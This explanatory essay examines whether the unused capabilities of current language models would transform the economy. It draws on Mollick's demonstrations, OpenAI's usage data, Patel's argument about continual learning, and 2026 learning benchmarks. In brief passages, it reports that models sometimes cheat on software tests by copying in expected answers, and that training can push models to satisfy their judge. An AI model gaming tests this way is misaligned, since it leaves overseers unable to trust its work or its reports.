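# Do the unused capabilities of today's language models justify expecting a transformed economy?

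## What is meant by unused capability and by transformative impact

A large language model is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then train it further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Many people who study or sell these models believe there is a large gap, usually called the capability overhang, between what existing AI models can do and what people and organisations do with them.

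Two reports give an idea of how much capability goes unused. In *The Overhang*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick (2026) described asking GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to turn the 1977 computer game Zork into a three-dimensional action game. Zork is all text, so the model had to decide what the house and the monsters looked like and how a typed command to fight a troll should become a fight. It produced a playable game, which Mollick estimated would have taken people weeks. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) had reported on people who used ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of its chatbot that companies pay for, at least monthly. Of these users, 19 per cent had never tried its data analysis and 12 per cent had never used it to search.

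### Three gaps under one name

The word "overhang" covers at least three gaps, and they have different causes.

One gap is between what a model does when somebody simply types a question and the best results anyone can get from it. Elicitation means narrowing this gap by giving an already trained model better prompts, tools, more computation per answer or light further training. A standard example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that researchers published the technique 19 months after the paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. During that time, a publicly released model was much more capable than people thought.

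Elicitation can also work through a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of the real software problems in the SWE-Bench test unaided, and between 14 and 23 per cent inside a scaffold named Devin. Users still find capabilities they did not expect. Mollick did not know that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it did so while making a trailer for his book.

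A second gap separates a capable model from a product that an ordinary firm can use. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes after arrival, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of its staff. Somebody has to connect the model to those documents, decide what it may see and change, and build a way to check its work. This takes both engineering and design. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, emphasized this gap and planned to address the overhang through better products.

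A firm can also buy a licence for every employee without changing any of its procedures. Aschenbrenner calls the tedious work of changing workflows and building the infrastructure around them "schlep". Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, that he still runs his working day much as before, though he knows he could use the models far more.

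Evidence about one of these gaps is easily mistaken for evidence about another. Mollick's game shows what a skilled user can get from a model, and Mollick stresses that he chose the project and knew enough about Zork to see where the result went wrong. The game is little evidence of whether a payroll department can buy a product that will run the payroll. The 19 per cent figure shows that people did not use a tool, but some of them may have had no data to analyse.

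### Where the word came from

The term "overhang" was first used about computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by a group that studies AI forecasting, defined a hardware overhang as having enough computers to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software. People could then use those computers to run copies of the first such system, so it would not stay rare and expensive for long. The idea is older than that entry. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a page on a forum where much of this discussion took place, lists a 2012 book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon among its references.

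After GPT-3 appeared, the forum post *Are we in an AI overhang?* used "overhang" in a wider sense, to mean that people had been able to build transformative AI for some time but had not done so because nobody had realised it was possible. The unused capability was still that of systems that did not yet exist. The author feared that GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and others to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

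Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the word "overhang" to a finished model. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted that March, Clark wrote that GPT-4 "has a capability overhang", meaning that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what they had released, and that everyone would find out together over the following years. Clark saw as much risk as promise in this, because nobody could list the possible misuses either.

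In a June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner added the term "unhobbling". He argued that models acquire great raw abilities in training but remain "hobbled in all sorts of dumb ways", and that fairly simple changes can release those abilities. His examples include chain-of-thought prompting, scaffolds, tools, longer inputs, and training on people's ratings of the model's answers. But he was forecasting that unhobbling, bigger computers and better algorithms would together produce AI able to do essentially any remote job by 2027. The same observation about hidden ability can therefore support a claim about today's models or about future ones.

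OpenAI took up the term in the winter of 2025–26. Altman told Kantrowitz in December that people at the company used to sort possible futures by two questions, whether very advanced AI would come soon or late and whether it would then take off slowly or fast. He now wanted to add a third, whether the overhang would be small or big. Apart from groups such as programmers, he said, most people were still asking models the kind of thing they had asked GPT-4. He had assumed that if models held a lot of value, the world would quickly work out how to use it.

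In January the overhang became a theme of public policy at OpenAI, which sells the tools whose wider use it recommends. Its definition varied from one document to the next. *Ending the Capability Overhang* defined it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users are using them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) defined it as the gap between what the tools can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries are "actually capturing". In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026), writing as head of OpenAI's programme for governments, defined it as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools "and everybody else". One of these gaps can close while another remains. A firm that uses AI all day but gains nothing from it has closed the gap in use but not the gap in value, and Osborne's gap would disappear if everyone used the models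 equally badly.

### Tasks, jobs and productivity

Arguments about the economic effect of AI depend on a few terms that are easy to mix up. A task is a single piece of work with a recognisable result, such as matching a month's invoices to a bank statement. A job is the set of tasks an employer assigns to one person, along with responsibility for the results. A bookkeeper's job, for example, may include matching invoices, chasing late payers, preparing tax returns and explaining a cash shortfall to the owner.

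Exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. If a model could help with six of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, a simple count would put exposure at 60 per cent. That figure does not mean that anyone uses AI for those six tasks, that the tasks take up 60 per cent of the working week, or that six bookkeepers in ten will lose their jobs.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people work better, but also when they get more equipment. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to all measured inputs, capital as well as labour, and economists use it to separate the two effects. In growth rates the usual approximation is:

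TFP growth ≈ growth in output per hour − (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Suppose a firm increases its equipment per hour worked by 15 per cent, and its output per hour rises by 10 per cent. If a third of income goes to capital, the extra equipment accounts for about 5 points of that rise, and growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for the other 5. Labour productivity could therefore climb in a country that invests heavily in data centres, while TFP hardly grows.

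### Four sizes of "transformative"

Hardly anyone who calls AI transformative attaches a number to the word, and its meanings differ enormously in scale.

The smallest is a large change in office work over several years. Mollick seems to mean something like this when he writes that current models are enough for "transformative impact in large sections of the economy". The Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) quotes a bolder claim of the same type from Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, that even if progress stalled completely, we should expect to see white-collar tasks automated within five years. Impact in this sense is measured by what happens to particular occupations, and it might show up clearly in national growth or barely at all.

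A larger claim is that AI will matter more than the internet did. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, says he has heard this claim made about existing systems and rejects it. Aschenbrenner came close to this claim in 2024, when he said that if progress stalled, language models "might still be as big of a deal as the internet". The comparison is hard to test because it requires agreement on how much the internet added to the economy.

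Economists are more likely to have in mind a lasting rise in productivity growth. The important word is "lasting". A technology that makes an economy 10 per cent more productive and then has no further effect has raised the level of output. To raise the growth rate for good, it has to keep delivering improvements, or help people to make new ones. Clark's forecast gives a sense of the magnitudes. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* reports that he expects growth of 3 to 5 per cent, where some optimists speak of 20 to 30. Rich economies have lately grown by around 2 per cent a year. At that pace output doubles in 35 years; at 4 per cent it takes about 18. (These are figures for the whole economy, which also grows when people work more hours in total.)

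In its largest sense, transformative impact means growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, when economies in which income per person had barely risen for centuries began to grow steadily. A comparable change now would multiply the growth rate. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* predicts that AI will enable "double-digit GDP growth"; at 10 per cent a year, an economy doubles in a little over seven years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years. But OpenAI's prediction is about what AI will bring as it advances, and the paper is about AI that can speed up research, so neither claims that the models now on sale would bring about such a change by themselves.

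Two people can expect the same economic effects from AI but mean different things by "transformative impact". For example, office workers might produce half of all output in an economy where productivity normally grows by 1.5 per cent a year. If AI raises their hourly output by 20 per cent over ten years and changes nothing else, total output ends up 10 per cent higher than it would have been. This adds nearly one percentage point to annual growth during those ten years, after which growth returns to 1.5 per cent.

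People can agree on these figures and still disagree about whether they describe a transformation. An office manager might say they do, because a department of sixty can now do its old work with fifty people. An economic historian might say they don't, because after a decade of faster growth the economy would grow at the same rate as before.

### If the models stopped improving

Forecasts about AI usually combine a prediction of how much the models will improve with a prediction of what people will do with them. The stalled-progress question involves only the second: if AI models stopped improving today, how much would the existing ones still change the economy as their use spread?

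The answer determines how much of the expected change depends on further research. If existing models are enough, a transformation of whatever size is coming even if research produces no better ones, and mostly its timing is uncertain. If they are not, the overhang is much weaker evidence than it appears, and the case for a transformed economy rests on a forecast of future models. The answer also affects the value of current investments. Kantrowitz suggested to Altman that if progress levelled off, the data centres now under construction might be worth less than their builders had assumed. Altman replied that he was confident the models would get much better, but that even with the model frozen at GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest at the time, there was a huge amount of value still to extract.

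People who discuss the question do not always make the same assumption about what stops improving. Altman assumed a fixed model. Bricken imagined that AI progress had stalled but that companies kept collecting data about office tasks and training on it, which allows much more improvement. A reasonable middle course is to allow elicitation, including light further training, but not new and more capable generations of models. The models that count as "today's" also depend on the date. Patel, in June 2025, meant systems such as Claude 4 Opus, and Mollick, in September 2026, meant GPT-6 Astra, so an answer that was right about the earlier model may be wrong about the later one.

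The stall is also not a prediction. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that while firms were still fitting intermediate models into their workflows, a far more capable system would arrive that they could take on like a remote employee, making much of that effort unnecessary. In that case nobody would ever put all of any one model's capabilities to use, and its full economic value could only be estimated.

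The answers fall into four broad views. Mollick and Altman think that today's models are already enough for very large changes, and that the main obstacle is that people don't know how to use them. Patel thinks the models still lack something essential, above all the ability to learn on the job as an employee does, and expects that without it less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. The third view is that the capability is real but diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and society, is slow because organisations, rules and habits have to change along with it. The fourth is that the gain would be modest even if nearly everyone used the models, because the work they can do or make cheaper is too small a part of what an economy produces.

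## The view that today's models are already enough

The boldest version of this view is Trenton Bricken's prediction that AI will automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalls. He and Sholto Douglas, a colleague at Anthropic, defended it in a 2025 conversation with Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. They conceded that models might stay uneven and never have general intelligence, and that companies might have to "hand spoon every single task" to the models. But they thought companies would do it anyway, because the work is worth so much.

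### Teaching a model one task at a time

Their confidence came from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, and the training makes whatever led to success more likely. This works best where success is easy to check, as in programming, where code can be run and tested. Douglas said the method had brought models to expert human performance in competitive programming and mathematics. He thought the existing algorithms would suffice for white-collar work too, provided companies had enough of the right data.

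Most office work happens on a screen, so an employer can record it. Douglas imagined a model that had learned from every screen in America. It would already know the basic steps and would need only occasional signals about results, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it. But a lot of office work has no such signal. Douglas gave the example of a great essay, which nobody can test the way they test a program. He also admitted that models sometimes cheat on software tests by copying in the expected answers.

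Douglas compared the price of the data with the salaries of everyone who does the work, and called the spending "trivially worthwhile". A hypothetical occupation of 100,000 people who each earn $60,000 has a wage bill of $6 billion a year. If $500 million of data and training lets a model do a tenth of that work, the savings would cover that spending in ten months, leaving aside the cost of running the model. In an occupation of 2,000 people on the same pay, it would take more than forty years. The argument is therefore strongest for large occupations in which everyone does similar work.

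Douglas's answers about tax returns support the same conclusion. Patel asked whether a model could do his taxes by the end of 2026, which would mean searching his inbox for hotel bookings and working out which purchases were business expenses. Douglas was sure a model could fill in expense reports, but he said the whole return depended on whether somebody at one of the companies cared enough to train a model on the tax code. Bricken added that the companies had far too few people to work on all the obvious projects.

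The argument requires little generalisation across tasks. A model that has learned bookkeeping need not be any better at insurance claims, because somebody will teach it insurance claims separately. But the model does have to cope with variation within a task. After training on the invoices of a thousand firms, it still has to handle the next firm, where everyone in the office knows that one supplier always bills in the wrong currency. Patel replied that people pick up such things on the job and that models can't.

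Their scenario assumes that progress stalls but still includes all this training, so a firm at the end of the five years would be buying a considerably better model than it can buy today. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the models now on sale are enough. No one will see their scenario play out, because progress has continued.

### Mollick's demonstrations

Mollick has made his claim about several generations of models, each of which people could already use. In November 2024, he wrote in *The Present Future*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that even if development stopped that day, years of change would follow as people fitted GPT-4-class systems into their lives. At the end of 2025, he told Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of his business school, that the change was "baked in" and that ten years of disruption would follow even without further development,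 though he also said that AI was probably not yet responsible for any large change in the labour market. By September 2026, he was writing that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work if someone guided them properly.

Mollick's evidence consists mostly of things he has made, such as the Zork game. He also asked Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the library of the Italian novelist Umberto Eco, who kept tens of thousands of books in his Milan apartment. The model could not find a floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two library catalogues, reading the spines frame by frame and inferring how the rooms fitted together. It placed about 5,000 books it could identify among 27,000 shelf slots, marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown, and drew fog over the bookcases the cameras had never reached.

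GPT-6 Astra took 45 minutes to make a film trailer for Mollick's book. The model wrote a script, built an animated scene and worked out how to generate voices, music and sound effects. Mollick rejected its first joke and found the result more ominous than he wanted, then asked for an action-film version. The model used its animation as a storyboard, operated a separate video generator through his browser and edited the shots together. Mollick made none of the production decisions and did not always know how the model was doing the work.

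These projects are good evidence that a general model can turn a long, loosely described task into a finished product, choosing its own tools. They are weaker evidence of what a firm would get. Mollick chose and corrected the other projects himself, as he did with Zork, and he writes that none of them "happened on their own". Mistakes in this kind of work, such as putting one of Eco's novels on the wrong shelf, also do little harm.

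An incident from 2024 suggests how much the expertise matters. Mollick asked Claude to shop on Walmart's website as a naive customer and write up what it found, and he judged the reports "quite solid". A reader who tests websites professionally disagreed, commenting under the One Useful Thing essay that such tests usually turn up plenty of irritations and Claude had reported none. The reader then looked for pillar candles on the site and soon ran into several irritations, including a search that returned nothing because of a typo.

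Mollick reasonably answers that firms already employ the experts they need. An accountant who can glance at a spreadsheet and sense that something is wrong is well placed to supervise a model doing accounts. He argues that most people don't bring what they know to the AI, and that those who do get much more out of it. If he is right, firms would need to persuade their existing staff to work as he does, rather than hire people like him. That would be a smaller obstacle, though firms would still need accountants to supervise the model.

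### What "jagged AGI" leaves out

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Mollick called the best models of spring 2025 a "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025), meaning that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people live and work, but so unreliable in others that it often took human expertise to tell which areas were which.

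Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, applied the term to a much stronger model. He defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 almost met this standard. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. As he points out, it also leaves out most actual jobs, because they involve more than using a computer.

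In a test that came close to a job, Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan. Fable estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent.

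Nobody knows whether the business would have worked, because Mollick stopped before it started trading. He worried that customers would pay for something poor, and he did not know how the model would handle sales and marketing. He suspected that he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week. That would still be a remarkable business for one person to run on the side, though it would take far more than 20 minutes a month.

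He also asked for a website recreating a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result and thought it would have taken people months. Fable's early attempts had problems, though. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident readings of the poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each of these problems, and the model then fixed it in minutes.

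Of the weaknesses Mollick concedes, the most important for the economic argument is that models can produce work that is correct but misses the point. Firms find this harder to catch than wrong sums, which they can check with a second calculation, and Mollick says that simple errors are no longer the main problem. Someone who knows what good work looks like has to read the output, and the time they spend reduces whatever the model saved.

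### OpenAI's sevenfold gap

Mollick shows what one skilled person can do with the models, and OpenAI tried to measure how far most people are from using them that way. In its January 2026 report, *Ending the Capability Overhang*, OpenAI found that typical power users draw on about seven times the "thinking capabilities" that typical users do.

The measure covers only reasoning tokens, the words or pieces of words that a reasoning model generates as working before it answers a hard question. OpenAI counted these tokens for each active monthly user of ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month subscription, so that everyone compared had the same tools. It then compared the user at the 95th percentile, whom it called a power user, with the user in the middle. The power user used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. Power users therefore ask for more reasoning each time and, by a rough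 division of the overall gap by the gap per message, send more than twice as many messages.

OpenAI compared more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users and found that the leading countries used three times as much reasoning per person as the lagging ones. It based the comparison on the median Plus subscriber in each country, as it explained in a companion paper on the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, which may show that advanced use does not depend on wealth. It may also reflect who subscribes, since $20 a month is a lot of money in Pakistan and the people who pay it probably have a serious use in mind. OpenAI acknowledged this bias, but also argued that its figures understate the overhang because they leave out its most advanced users.

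A bigger problem is that reasoning tokens measure input rather than useful output. A person can use many of them on a badly framed question or a useless puzzle. The heaviest users of almost anything, from mobile data to public libraries, use several times as much as the median user, but that gap doesn't by itself show that the median user is wasting an opportunity.

Heavy users may also have work that happens to suit AI. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reported OpenAI figures showing that employees of business customers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median user. The gap was widest for coding, at 17-fold. Some of that is surely because programmers use AI more than people in other jobs, such as nurses, who would not get the same results by copying programmers' habits.

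OpenAI offered some evidence that deeper use helps. In a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, those who used the more advanced features reported saving more time. But the workers estimated their own savings, and people whose work suits these features would both use them more and save more time. Osborne went further, writing that the differences between countries "already translate into real productivity gains", but the report contains no measure of output to support this. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* made a similar complaint, and added that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI.

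OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in the idea of an overhang. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, reported that Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote about the overhang after returning from the World Economic Forum in Davos. Friar said that "frontier users" use seven times as much intelligence as the average user, but the figure is a count of tokens, and calling it intelligence overstates what was measured. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, closely following its computing capacity, and the overhang report also promotes the company's partnerships with governments.

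Friar wrote that the finance chiefs she met in Davos were convinced that AI was coming, but that for them deployment depended on returns, clean data and simpler systems. She called this "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap". That is a problem for a company that sells subscriptions, because a better chatbot won't clean a customer's data.

Without OpenAI's evidence, the case has no figures on how unevenly people use the models, but Mollick's demonstrations and the argument about wages and data remain. Anyone can open and try several of the demonstrations. *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026) introduces Mollick as someone who tests new models independently and takes no funding from AI companies, though he gets early access to some models. Bricken and Douglas, who make the argument about wages and data, work for a company that would profit if they were right, but readers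 can check their reasoning without trusting them.

### From skilled users to ordinary firms

This view holds only if ordinary firms can use the models' hidden ability at a cost they can accept. Suppose an employee who costs $50 an hour takes five hours to write a report, so each report costs $250. A model drafts it for $10, the employee spends an hour checking the draft, and one draft in five is so poor that she has to write the report herself from scratch. The average cost falls to $110. If checking takes four hours instead, the average cost is $260, and the firm is better off without the model. The drafts are equally good in both cases, but in the second it is harder to tell a good draft from a bad one.

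The price of the model matters too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a comment on Mollick's essay, Downes (2026) found the demonstrations convincing but could not repeat them because he could not afford more than a few minutes of Fable. Firms have more money, and they don't always need the best model. Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that Fable was incredible but so expensive that programmers began to sort their work, since cheaper models were good enough for most of the code they needed. This supports the view, because it suggests that a lot of useful work does not need the most expensive model. It also means that the most striking demonstrations overstate what firms will choose to buy.

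Finally, the view requires all this to happen without better models. In 2024, Mollick expected that more work on the systems around a model would reduce errors and costs, even if nobody released a new one. This is hard to check while companies keep releasing new models. A firm that got nothing from AI in 2024 and a lot in 2026 may have learned to use it, or may have bought a better model. The clearest evidence for the view would be firms that kept getting more out of the same model long after its release.

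## The view that the models themselves still lack something essential

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that a firm could keep getting more out of the same model for long. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he argued that America's largest companies hold back from AI because it is hard to get humanlike work out of a language model, not because their managers are stodgy. He thought this would stay hard as long as the models lacked continual learning, the lasting improvement from experience that an employee shows over months.

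### What an editor learns and a model doesn't

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to make the models useful for his podcast. He wanted them to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, although short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output should suit a language model perfectly.

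A new human editor might also start at five out of ten. But Patel's editors noticed what his audience liked and what excited him, found better ways to do their daily work, and became extremely good. The model didn't improve, and Patel still paid a person to rewrite transcripts even though Claude 4 Opus could do it.

Patel explained the difference using the example of learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In his hypothetical alternative, a student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched the instrument. Patel thinks nobody would learn this way, however good the notes became, and that people who keep rewriting a prompt are trying to teach a model the same way.

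The problem comes from how the models store what they know. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its answers, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can also learn from its context, the text of the current session. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he showed it his own rewrites, it began to make good suggestions. It lost what it had learned when the session ended. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

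Patel therefore expected that if AI progress stopped, models would take over many tasks but could not work as employees, and less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. He expected much the same even if companies collected far more data about office work, which directly contradicted Bricken and Douglas.

Patel (2025) gave his reason six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner he attended, a biologist talked about looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the training would have to fit the way one particular lab prepares its slides, and somebody would have to repeat it for the lab's next small task. He believes most jobs involve a hundred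 such judgements a day, and that they change from one day to the next.

Douglas's comparison of training costs with wages gives little reason to train a model for tasks like this, because doing so would save only a small part of one person's pay. The two sides therefore disagree about what share of office work is common to many employers rather than specific to one, and neither has measured it.

Patel's 25 per cent is also a guess, and it is a high upper limit. In a country with 60 million white-collar workers, it would allow for the loss of almost 15 million jobs, which most people would call a transformation of office work. He can hold this view and still agree with Mollick that large changes are coming.

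### Whether slow diffusion is an excuse

Many people explain the modest use of AI by saying that new technology always takes a long time to spread. In the December essay, Patel called this "cope", a comforting excuse for models that cannot do the work. He borrowed the writer Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately, and that a truly humanlike AI could do the same.

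Patel thinks such an AI would be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive. A firm that had found a good AI worker could start another copy. Companies hire people all the time despite this risk, so Patel concludes that they would rush to hire AI workers if the models were good enough.

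This view underrates how much existing arrangements help an employer hire a person. A firm hiring a bookkeeper can use a standard contract, call her last employer, and know roughly who is responsible if money goes missing. The bookkeeper also has a reputation to protect. If the firm gives its accounts to a model instead, it has to work out for itself what the model may access or change and who pays for a wrong transfer. The firm would face these obstacles at first even if the model were perfectly humanlike. Immigrants face some of them too, as when foreign doctors have to wait for a licence.

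Still, a firm can test a model in ways it can't test an applicant. It can give the model last year's invoices and compare the results with its staff's work, and what it learns about one copy applies to all the others. If the savings were as large as a whole salary, insurers and lawyers would have good reason to settle the missing contracts and unclear liability. Those problems could plausibly delay the adoption of a humanlike AI by some years, but they wouldn't explain well why firms still held back after that.

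Patel also compared the AI companies' revenue with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year, and put it at about a ten-thousandth of that. His figure was too low even then, since OpenAI's annualised revenue alone was about a thousandth of $20 trillion. Revenue also measures only what sellers can charge. Competition, which Patel expects to stay fierce, keeps prices down, so customers may gain a good deal more than they pay. It would be surprising, though, if they gained a thousand times more.

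This argument works best against the belief that today's models are already as good as employees. It is much weaker against the view that they are powerful tools, because a firm has to redesign its work around a tool in a way that it doesn't for a new colleague.

### More training, or better notes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the models' shortfall is a matter of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does to a model. Models are worse at this because they judge their own work less reliably, particularly when training pushes them to satisfy the judge, and because they learn less from each example. An editor may need to hear only once that Patel dislikes a certain kind of joke, while a model might need to see hundreds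 of cases. Greenblatt said that models were improving in both respects.

He suspected that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. If so, Patel's five out of ten was partly due to the missing product, which makes it weaker evidence about what the models could learn.

Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning on the job limits AI at most useful tasks. His example was software, where models in 2025 could not match three hours of a person's work because they got confused or planned badly. Progress since then supports him. By September 2026, according to Mollick, models could do work that would take a person weeks if they had guidance, and they had improved this much without learning on the job as an employee does. But Greenblatt shared Patel's doubt that AI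 would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

Patel's comparison of models with employees also leaves out how much employers and schools invest in people. Some recruits take years to become worth their salaries, and an American doctor trains for about a decade after leaving school. Hardly any firm has put comparable effort into teaching a model its own work, and doing so would be foolish when a better model may appear within months. If progress stalled, that effort would keep its value, so more firms would make it, and existing models would become more useful than today's experience suggests.

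In a LessWrong discussion of continual learning, one commenter imagined a company training a model for legal work and then for the law of one country, after which a big law firm would train it further for its own departments. This scheme suits a large law firm much better than a podcast with a few editors. The commenter suspected that existing capabilities could displace more than 25 per cent of current jobs, but did not claim that white-collar employment would fall by as much, since many of those people could find new work. Patel's figure was about employment disappearing, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict.

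Having the model write things down is a cheaper substitute for training. *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, describes a model that writes two kinds of text after each task: a few short notes that it will always see, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", and longer documents that it can look up when needed. The post roughly estimates how long a model could keep adding notes if it can hold a million tokens of text and needs half of that for the current task. At ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it would fill the other half in 50 days. At only 1,000 tokens a day in total, it would take 500 days.

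The main difficulty is therefore deciding what to write, rather than running out of space. The model has to work out what information a fresh copy of itself would lack and predict how that copy will interpret the note. Early memory features stored a lot of irrelevant facts, and some models then brought them up at every opportunity. Patel had a related complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which summarises long sessions to save space. It would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. A programmer can often prevent this by writing the reason next to the code. Patel doubts that this would work for an editor's sense of timing, which even the editor may not be able to put into words.

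### What tests of learning found in 2026

Researchers spent much of 2026 trying to measure whether models get better with experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave models sequences of related problems in six fields. In one field, a model had to answer 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names, where some prices were in dollars and others in cents. A model that remembered these quirks could answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats to see whether the model would drop what was no longer true.

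They ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once starting afresh every time, and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) ÷ (maximum score − score from a fresh start)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The models did learn from experience, but even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with just the full history kept in its context, achieved only 25.4 per cent of the possible improvement. Systems with special memory software mostly did worse, and one gained 8.6 per cent at twice the cost. Models often stuck to a wrong early belief even after feedback had shown that it was wrong.

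*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) resembles a job more closely. Professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, with each series set in a single role. In one, an engineer reviews the design of an old computer chip, diagnoses a fault, repairs it, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers. The model has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the series, even though it could revise each failed attempt once.

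These results are weaker evidence about learning than the name suggests. The system passed 86 per cent of the first assignments and then, among the series in which it had not yet failed, between 66 and 85 per cent at each later step. Failure rates like these, repeated over five steps, are enough to leave few series complete. To pass an assignment, the system had to satisfy every item on a checklist averaging 27 items. The researchers also did not run the same systems with their memory wiped between series, which would have shown how much the retained knowledge helped.

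Newer models have done better on a test that does make such a comparison. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models played an obscure board game ten times, taking notes as they went. Their score was the number of objectives, out of 21, that they reached in the better of the last two games, and this was compared with scores from runs of only two games. In July 2026, practice made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was reaching five more objectives after ten games than after two in one version of the test, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* then reported substantial improvement from Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models.

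Patel's claim that models don't get better with practice is therefore out of date, at least for a game. But the game has fixed rules and a score, and ten sessions of two to four hours amount to about a week's work for a person. Patel's test for an AI video editor was whether, after six months, it would understand his taste and audience as well as a human editor would, and nobody has run a test like that. An outside audit of the board game also found in July that models filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected, which would do more damage over six months than over ten games.

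Epoch found that more capable models take better notes, so much of this improvement came from new models. If progress had stopped when Patel wrote in June 2025, models might have remained poor at learning from notes, however long firms waited. If it stopped now, firms would at least keep models that can learn a game from their own notes.

### Superintelligence by 2030, but not from GPT-6

In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn office work as easily as a person does. Some people told him it would happen sooner, because AI would take over AI research and solve the problem itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who replied to the June essay, expected this by the end of 2028. Patel found the idea very implausible, because he could not see how a machine without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had been working on for most of a century.

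Patel has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His main reason was that within three years AI had gone from adding unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. It had done so without showing much sign that it could ask deep new questions. He concluded that a machine can do important research without learning the way people do, provided it can check its results.

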